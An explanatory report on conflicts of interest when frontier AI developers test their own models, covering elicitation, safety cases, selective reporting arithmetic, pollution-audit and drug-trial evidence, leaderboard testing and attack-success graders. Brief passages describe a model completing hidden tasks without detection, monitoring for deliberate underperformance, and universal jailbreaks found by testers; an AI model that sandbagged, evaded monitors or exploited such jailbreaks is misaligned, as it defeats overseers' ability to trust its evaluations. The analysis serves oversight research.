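# When AI Developers Test Their Own Models: Conflicts of Interest and the Credibility of Safety Evidence

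## What do AI developers test about their own models, and how do the results become a safety case?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They choose and run most of these tests themselves, interpret the results and publish the report, a practice known as self-assessment. The company has a stake in the results, because a bad one can delay a product or force the company to restrict it. Regulators, customers and outside researchers mostly have to work from what the developer publishes.

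### The main terms

A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Anthropic ran several on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released to vetted users on September 1, 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter safeguards. One of the evaluations was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

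**Red teaming** is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated red teaming, in which other AI models wrote prompts to trick a model into giving harmful help. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's methods in advance. Anthropic also uses the term for sessions in which experts plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls these sessions expert probing.

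**Elicitation** is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. In one cybersecurity test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let the model make a single uninterrupted attempt, then repeated the exercise with software that prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an older generation of models, in which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. When other researchers put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

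A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy that sets which capability thresholds trigger which safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, which the company derives from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity in July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Two months later, Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical, where the framework requires safeguards even for internal use.

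The **system card** is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long. Developers can also revise a card after publication. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the card's scores on a medical benchmark because it had misconfigured the original runs. Google's equivalent for its newest model is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose cybersecurity chapter covers threat models, threshold assessment, elicitation, external testing and conclusions, in that order.

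A **safety case** is an organised argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Google DeepMind has published one for AI, which outside reviewers have since examined. The nearest equivalent in the Mythos 5.1 release is Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic presents it as numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. After Mythos 5.1 did better than any earlier Claude model on a test of completing hidden tasks without detection, Anthropic revisited this claim and argued that it still held, partly because the company had moved to a stronger monitoring model in the meantime.

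### From a test run to a published claim

In the same card, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a threshold the company labels CB-2. Readers can trace almost the entire history of this claim. It involved a number of choice points, which are decisions in testing or reporting that can change the result. Readers usually cannot see these decisions, but Anthropic disclosed many of them in this case.

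The process begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what stands in their way. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help them significantly. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic wrote this definition in its own framework before testing the model. That order follows ordinary practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from established standards a sequence of stages in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it gathers evidence.

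Nobody can directly test the making of a novel weapon, so the developer has to choose stand-in tasks. Anthropic chose two automated tasks with Dyno Therapeutics, an outside company. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Because the data are unpublished, the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

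Developers must also choose which version of a model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, and developers also make "helpful-only" variants that are meant to comply with any request, because refusing a dangerous task lowers a model's score even if it is able to do the task. Anthropic ran the RNA task on the final Mythos 5.1, but generally used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot for expert red teaming. A line at the start of the card's risk summary lists the final snapshot as the version used for all the evaluations, and the difference is disclosed only in the detailed chapter.

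Someone must also decide how many resources to give the model. Anthropic gave it two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and eight separate attempts. Human participants were told to spend two to three hours at most. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the price of a million tokens at $50 and estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. It says a larger budget would probably have raised the model's score. Anthropic also ran a second version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The gain may have come from the reports, so this version does not show whether a larger budget alone would have raised the score.

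Dyno graded the outputs by the rubric it uses for human candidates. The prediction score was a rank correlation, which reaches 1 when the predicted order of the sequences matches the true order. The design score was the true function of the best sequence the model proposed. Anthropic chose which figures to publish. Beginning with Mythos 5, the previous model in the line, it added the correlation for the top 5% of sequences and the median design score, because these distinguish recent models more clearly. It kept the older measures for comparison with people.

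Anthropic had defined two benchmarks for that comparison. The model's mean score had to beat the 75th percentile of human participants to pass the first, and the best participant to pass the second. Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both prediction and design. On prediction, it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human, so it would have passed the second benchmark if Anthropic had counted the best attempt instead of the mean. The mean is a reasonable way to compare a model with people, but a weapon-maker who could tell which attempt was best would use that one.

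Anthropic concluded that the model matches top performers in the American job market on this kind of task. It still judged that the model falls short of CB-2, because it treats the RNA task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", and gave much of the weight to sessions with human experts. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 on a usefulness scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the level of a world-leading specialist. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Reviewers found few new ideas, overly optimistic plans, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. However, in a 16-hour planning exercise about a crop disease, biologists worked with the model and with people skilled in using it, and graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only snapshot made some of the model's weaknesses look worse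 than they are, and says that this modestly lowers its confidence.

Anthropic used its own judgement to weigh this evidence. The chapter on chemical and biological risk gives the verdict in the first person plural and does not name the person or committee that approved it. The executive summary of Anthropic's card gives only the conclusion that the model falls short of the threshold, which the company holds "with some uncertainty". Google DeepMind (2025) also ends its assessments by explicitly determining whether a risk is acceptable. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of documents from four developers, readers who cannot follow each step from measurement to claim are left with a summary of the institution's judgement that they can only partly trace. Based on the public evidence, the LessWrong reviewers agreed with Anthropic's verdict, but they objected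 that it may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it.

### The argument drawn as a tree

Safety engineers often set out such reasoning in a form called claims, arguments, evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a document or measurement, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Anthropic's CB-2 verdict is an inability claim, meaning that it locates the model's safety in what the model cannot do. The company argues for it in prose. As a tree, the reasoning looks roughly like this, with "own" marking Anthropic's own work and "shared" marking tests in which an outside organisation had a hand:

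```
TOP CLAIM: Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists needed
to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.
|
+-- A. Rare expertise is the main barrier to such weapons.
|      +-- Threat model in Anthropic's framework          (own)
|
+-- B. The testers drew out nearly all the model can do.
|      +-- Helpful-only version for expert sessions       (own)
|      +-- Budgets of time, tokens and attempts           (own)
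|      +-- Monitoring found no deliberate
|          underperformance                               (own)
|
+-- C. Even so, the model lacks skills a specialist has.
       +-- Expert red teaming: no score of 4 out of 4     (own)
       +-- Anthropic fellows' weapon plans: only
           marginally feasible                            (own)
       +-- Planning exercise with Frontier Design Group:
           specialists keep a modest edge                 (shared)
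       +-- RNA and virus-shell tasks with Dyno:
           strong scores, which count against C           (shared)
```

Anthropic produced six of the eight leaves on its own. Branch B matters most to the argument and has the weakest support. A successful run proves that a model has an ability, but a failed run may only mean that the testers tested it badly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They accept a less strict standard where the danger is human misuse, because testers then only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the dangerous ability. Even that standard is hard to meet when the attacker might be a state.

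A tree of this kind can also hide a missing step. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for a cybersecurity safety case because it puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Branch C has the same gap. The fact that no expert gave a 4 supports the sub-claim only if there is also an explanation of why so small a panel would have noticed a level-4 model. Feakins and colleagues also object more broadly that AI developers argue from tests on the finished product. Aircraft engineers test too, but their case for safety rests mainly on decisions they made throughout the design.

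### Why developers do most of the testing

Frontier developers are in many respects best placed to test their own models. They hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so they can retrain it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse test is easier to justify when testers have means that attackers lack, such as models without safety training and the freedom to train a model specifically for the dangerous task. A developer has both from the start, while an outsider has them only if the developer grants them.

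Computing power and skilled staff matter as much. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review the method, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat them. It changed the final procedure in response to the assessors' comments.

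Some tests would be very hard for anyone but the developer to run, because they use the company's confidential data. For example, to judge whether a model could replace its researchers, Anthropic gives the model the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment in the company's own systems and has it diagnose a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

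Developers can also start testing earlier than outside evaluators. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the reports on internal use that laws in California, New York and the European Union require from developers. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. METR, an outside evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment of the model's research abilities mainly on information that Anthropic supplied.

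Test results are more useful when they come early enough for the developer to act on them. Before launching Astra, OpenAI determined that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In response, the company encrypted the model's files, tightened access to them, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

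## How does a stake in the answer change what a test result is worth?

If OpenAI had reached the opposite finding about Astra, it would not have had to pause any internal work. A company in that position has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to find the truth and another reason to prefer one answer. The conflict comes from the arrangement, so it exists before anyone runs a test and would exist even if everyone at the company were honest.

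Honesty solves only part of the problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite earlier research suggesting that auditors with deep ties to a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer is honest, because a scrupulous developer and a careless one may publish identical reports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

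### Four routes from the stake to the result

The most familiar problem is **selective reporting**, in which a developer runs several tests, or several versions of one test, and publishes only the results that suit it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes for example that some developers have published results only for models with their safeguards switched on. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards.

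A developer can publish every test run and still mislead readers if its team made only a weak effort to elicit the model's capabilities. The team has little reason to spend another month on elicitation if success would delay its own product. McCaslin and colleagues note that a reader often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model or of the testers.

A developer can read ambiguous results in its own favour. Anthropic, for example, had to decide how much the near-tie in the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5.1 mattered. Readers cannot know whether a tester with no model to release would have given it more weight.

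A developer can also bias a result by stopping early. Suppose a test produces an alarming score. Engineers look for a fault in the test, find one, fix it and run the test again. This time the score is reassuring, so they stop without looking for more faults. Each step is defensible, and some reruns are clearly justified, such as those OpenAI made after misconfiguring Astra's medical benchmark. The bias comes from checking alarming scores more carefully than reassuring ones. Deadlines add to it, and McCaslin and colleagues report that evaluation teams often work under intense time pressure.

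### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much selective reporting can matter. Suppose that out of 1,000 models of some kind, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

Suppose one developer runs the test once and reports the result, while another runs five versions of it, using different prompts for example, and reports the most favourable result. The second developer can report "not dangerous" unless all five versions indicate danger.

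```
ONE HONEST RUN, REPORTED "NOT DANGEROUS"
  Dangerous models:  200 x 0.20          =  40
  Safe models:       800 x 0.95          = 760
  Share dangerous:   40 / (40 + 760)     =  5%

BEST OF FIVE RUNS, REPORTED "NOT DANGEROUS"
  Dangerous models:  200 x (1 - 0.8^5)   = 134
  Safe models:       800 x (1 - 0.05^5)  = 800 (almost exactly)
  Share dangerous:   134 / (134 + 800)   = 14%
```

The two developers publish identical reports of the same test, but one report should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 5%, and the other only to about 14%. A reader who mistakes the second report for the first will underestimate the danger almost threefold.

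This also hurts honest developers. If a reader thinks it equally likely that a developer ran one version or picked the best of five, a "not dangerous" report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger only to about 10%. An honest developer's single run would justify an estimate of 5%, but the developer has no way to show that it didn't do four other runs.

The same arithmetic applies if a developer reruns the test after each alarm, up to five runs in all, and stops at the first reassuring result, because it will report "not dangerous" in exactly the same cases. Weak effort can do as much damage with a single run. If poor elicitation means the test catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the chance of danger after an honestly reported "not dangerous" is about 14%. Publishing every run would expose the selection but would not fix the weak effort.

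The same selection makes a report of danger stronger evidence. After one honest run, a flagged model has an 80% chance of being dangerous, since the test flags 160 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. A developer that reports the best of five results reports danger only when all five versions flag it. That happens for about 66 of the 200 dangerous models and practically none of the safe ones.

| Versions run, most favourable reported | Chance of danger after "not dangerous" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
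|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 8% | 98% |
| 5 | 14% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 18% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | just under 20% | over 99.99% |

With 20 versions, the reassuring report is almost worthless, because nearly every dangerous model can get one. Selection does not always have this effect. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random ones, and finds that the selected results can be more or less informative, depending on how the data are distributed. However, a reader who does not know that the results were selected cannot correct for it.

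*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a well-known paper on medical research, uses the same three standard quantities as this calculation: the prior probability that a claim is true, the power of the study and its error rate. It also concludes, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) summarise in a reply, that findings from individual studies become less likely to be true as more teams study the subject. If only the most striking result is published, five teams running one test each can create the same problem as one developer running five.

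The numbers also depend on the five versions erring independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Real versions share prompts, software and graders. If they always erred together, five runs would provide no more evidence than one, and a "not dangerous" report would bring the chance of danger back down to 5%. If they shared a single outcome half the time and erred independently the rest of the time, the chance of danger would be 10% after a "not dangerous" report and 85% after a "dangerous" one. The near-certainty in the right-hand column of the table is therefore fragile, because one flaw shared by all five versions can produce five false alarms.

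A developer could also choose versions of the test that fail on different models, which would weaken the evidence more than independent errors would. If each of five versions misses a different fifth of the dangerous models, every dangerous model passes one of them, so a reassuring report is no evidence that a model is safe.

### When a developer would rather look powerful

A developer may gain from a high score on some tests, although the discussion so far has assumed that it wants a low one. A model that can find flaws in well-defended software is a hazard, but customers will pay for that ability and investors will notice it. Bias in a test of such an ability can therefore raise the score instead of lowering it.

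The bias can also run toward reporting danger. If the developer runs five versions of the test and publishes the most impressive result, it will report danger for almost all of the 200 dangerous models, but also for about 181 of the 800 safe ones. A model reported as dangerous then has only a 52% chance of being dangerous, compared with 80% under honest reporting. A report of safety from this developer would be close to conclusive.

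A reader therefore has to work out which result the developer wanted from each test. The developer may want both a high score and a low one, because a score just under the threshold would let it advertise a strong model without triggering the most expensive safeguards. This is a guess about incentives, not a finding about any company, but it means that "developers understate danger" is too simple a rule for correcting their reports.

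### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued around 1981 that a company with private information about its product will end up disclosing all of it, because buyers will assume the worst about anything it leaves out. If this argument applied to AI developers, much of the worry about them testing their own models would be unnecessary.

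Suppose products range in quality from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and sellers can either prove their product's quality or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would guess the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving it. Buyers would then assume that silent sellers had a 1, 2 or 3 and guess 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove it too. The guess would fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. Applied to AI, it suggests that readers should treat a missing safety result as a failed one, and that developers, knowing this, would publish everything.

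The argument in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) assumes that the seller may conceal data but cannot misreport them, that communication costs nothing, and that the buyer can detect any withholding. Lecture slides titled *Disclosure models* (2025) add that the market must know that the company always has the information.

Frontier AI testing does not meet these conditions well. Readers usually do not know how many versions of a test a developer ran, or whether it ran the test at all. A company with a bad result can therefore say nothing and look the same as one that never ran the test. Milgrom also analysed a case where the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller reports the most favourable items and the buyer discounts them accordingly, much as a reader of the best-of-five report would. The buyer can do this because they know how many items there were. The case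 that matters most here is one where nobody can verify the number of items, which Milgrom suggested studying but did not explore.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some details of a biological test could help people misuse AI, and recommend that developers give those details to an independent third party instead of publishing them. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Because developers can have good reasons for silence, readers cannot hold it against them with much confidence.

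A company may also prefer not to know how good its product is. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, review theories of why disclosure falls short. In one, sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. In another, a seller withholds good news because publishing it now would make it harder to explain staying silent later. Weak effort in AI testing has the same attraction as not collecting data, because a developer cannot withhold a dangerous result that it never obtained.

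Readers would also have to be suspicious enough when a result is withheld, and participants in a laboratory experiment were not. Jin and colleagues had 324 people play a simple version of the disclosure game, in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it about 95% of the time. Most senders with a 2 did not, although the theory predicts that they would. They earned more by withholding it, because receivers guessed too high when they were told nothing.

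Over 45 rounds, players came to behave as theory predicts only when they learned the hidden number after every round. General statistics on how often senders disclosed did not have the same effect. Readers of AI safety reports seldom get the kind of feedback that worked, because they may never learn of a dangerous result that a company withholds.

Even those with good results may not disclose them. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a finding that the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene ratings, while those rated somewhat lower do, to stand out from worse ones. An AI developer's audiences also want different things. The same high score on a hacking test may please investors and alarm regulators, so if the developer withholds its score, there is no single worst result for everyone to assume.

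The argument still partly holds when an omission is easy to notice. If a developer published results from a particular test with each of its last four models but not with the fifth, readers know that the test exists and roughly what it costs to run and publish. They can reasonably ask why the results are missing, and think worse of the model if they get no answer.

### Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials

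The best experimental evidence on how a stake in the result affects testing comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules included sensible safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

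The plants that Duflo and colleagues studied under this system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The researchers infer that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different auditing arrangement for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the remaining plants to check how accurate the ordinary audits were.

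At the plants that still paid their own auditors, the auditors' reports differed widely from the engineers' measurements. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

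The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%, though readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. The same auditor reported higher pollution at plants that were not paying it than at plants that were. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not from better auditors signing up for the reform.

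The experiment changed four things together, so the randomisation cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. Applying them to AI needs particular care because the auditors in Gujarat apparently made up readings, and nothing in the evidence here suggests that frontier developers do the same. The finding about incentives does carry over, and Brundage and colleagues accordingly want AI companies to explore ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the company they audit.

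Drug trials are a closer comparison because the bias persists even in studies that look well run. Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in weighing medical evidence, pooled 75 papers in its systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The papers compared studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with other studies. Together they cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

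The usual checks for bias did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, the practice of hiding who receives which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than in other studies, which suggests a favourable reading of the data. On harms, the outcome closest to what a safety test measures, Cochrane found only four papers to pool, and the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

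One weakness of Cochrane's comparison is that companies might sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective in trials that its manufacturer sponsored.

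Most of this difference came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and including the unpublished trials shrank the effect. The aspects of trial design that Oostrom could observe explained little of it. The effect was also smaller once journals required researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom's result shows, in real data, how a set of studies can mislead readers even when each study is trustworthy on its own, because of which studies get published.

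### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI concerns performance, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score and a public ranking, which companies advertise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model, with no obligation to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the three months leading up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

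Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less useful because it gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

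LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. The gap was noise, since the models were identical, but that does not answer the criticism, because a provider that can discard its unlucky scores and keep the lucky one can raise its rank through noise alone. The margins were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

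LMArena's better defence, as reported by The Decoder, is that private testing helps companies find the version people like best. That is a good reason to test many versions, but it does not justify publishing the winning score as if it came from a single attempt. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove the bias.

Singh and colleagues' criticism of Meta also warrants some caution. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody outside Meta can say how much it gained. Several of them also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The paper discloses this, but it is the same kind of conflict of interest they describe. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case, but they treat similar selection in safety testing as a future possibility and do not claim that it has happened.

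The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules, first after a related complaint that Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on April 30, 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Another version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company to confirm in writing that a model it tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

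These rules stop a company from earning a score with one model and releasing another, but they still allow it to test 27 versions in private and release the one with the luckiest score.

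## Which kinds of safety evidence lose most when the developer produces them?

A new round of votes would show whether a leaderboard score was luck, but much safety evidence is harder to check. The damage a developer's stake can do depends on which choices the developer controls, whether an outsider could notice a distortion, and how far the distortion could move the result. The table gives rough assessments of these factors for nine kinds of evidence. Those lower down generally lose more credibility when the developer produces them. The sizes of the distortions illustrate what is possible and are not estimates of what any company has done.

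| Kind of evidence | What the developer chooses | Could an outsider detect a distortion? | How large could it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated dangerous capability | Task, number of attempts, human help | Usually, if the developer shares the working result | Small for whether the model can do it, larger for how reliably |
| Score on a fixed public benchmark | Prompts, tools, scoring rules | Yes, if outsiders can run the same model | Usually a few points, but a scoring rule can change everything |
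| Test of safeguards | Attacks, grader, cutoff for success | Often, by attacking the released product | Fourfold from the grader alone |
| Trial with human novices | Participants, comparison group, sample size | Partly, from a full protocol, but repeating the trial is slow | Enough to hide a doubling of the success rate |
| Red teaming that found nothing | Attacks, attackers, when to stop | Only by finding an attack that works | No limit for attacks nobody tried |
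| Claim that the model cannot do something | Threat model, stand-in tasks, elicitation effort | Rarely, without the same access and budget | Sevenfold in one cybersecurity measure, with no known maximum |
| Assessment of dispositions | Scenarios, model version, definition of misbehaviour | Partly, for released models | Unknown |
| Internal logs and incident counts | What to monitor, what counts as an incident | Hardly ever, without access to the logs | As large as the share of incidents missed |
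| Overall judgement that risk is low | Weight of each result, acceptable level of risk | The reasoning can be checked, the weighing mostly cannot | Enough to reverse the conclusion |

### Why a success is easier to trust than a failure

Outsiders can more easily check a developer's claim that its model has a dangerous ability than a claim that it lacks one. Suppose a developer reports that its model found a flaw in a widely used program and wrote code that exploits it. An outsider who has the code can run it. If it works, the developer's motives hardly matter, and neither do any earlier attempts that failed. If the developer instead reports that the model found no flaw, it has no comparable evidence to share. It can publish the transcripts, but they may look much the same whether the model lacks the ability or had poor tools or too little time.

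Weak elicitation can only understate a model's capabilities, because more effort can turn a failure into a success but cannot undo a genuine success.

A demonstration can still mislead if a person supplied the crucial step or the testers simplified the target. Repeated attempts can also make a model look more reliable than it is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models unlimited attempts at each question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. When they told the models after each attempt whether it was correct, the final score was about twice the first-try score. A developer that published only the final score would be right that its model can reach those answers, but a user without an answer key would get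 far fewer of them.

### Benchmarks that outsiders can run again

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a fixed public benchmark, so it is risky for a developer to invent or inflate a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published scores for eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. None of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the scores came from the developers themselves, and six of those were higher than Epoch's, but the largest gap was 2.8 points and the average was about 1. A gap had to exceed roughly four to six points to be significant, so the comparison could not have settled whether a bias that small is real.

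*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for a different sign of bias. If developers trained for particular benchmarks or chose the flattering ones to report, their models should look stronger on the benchmarks developers publicise than on others. The difference was small and not statistically significant.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found a mild upward tilt in the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The study scored each model with many plausible prompts, and most of the published scores were above the median of those results. Developers could cause this without intending to mislead, if they report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

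Scoring rules can distort results far more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which the model Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark's released scoring method ignores unreadable answers, so it gives the model 100%. Counting every question gives 0.2%. The problem is obvious from the raw answers but not from the score alone.

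Rerunning a test also requires access to the same model, which outsiders are least likely to have when the test covers a dangerous subject. For example, outsiders without vetted access may be unable to repeat Anthropic's virology test of Mythos 5.1 because the public version's safeguards could block the questions.

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

Developers usually summarise a test of safeguards as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the model to produce something harmful. Testers often use another program to classify the outputs as harmful or harmless.

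In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated graders the same 520 responses from one older model, Llama-3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at 5.0%, which is also a judgement, though it follows a written rule. The most lenient grader missed 16 of the researcher's 26 successes, mostly responses to requests for fake news or fake reviews. The strictest flagged dozens of responses that the researcher considered harmless. Nearly all of these were refusals, apparently flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

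The attack success rate also depends on the score that counts as a success. One grader scored responses from 1 to 5. The rate across two models was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough, and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. A developer could cut its reported rate by more than two thirds by changing the cutoff after the test, without changing the model or the attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use attack success rates that aren't comparable, for reasons like these. A claim that new safeguards halved the rate means little unless the attacks and the grader stayed the same.

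A safeguard test is still easier to check than many other kinds of evidence, because outsiders can attack the product themselves, and a single successful attack disproves a claim that none will work. Developers do miss such attacks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. The testers found several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. Criminals who found the same weaknesses would have had good reason to hide them, but the companies were able to use the testers' findings to strengthen their safeguards.

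### Trials of how much a model helps novices

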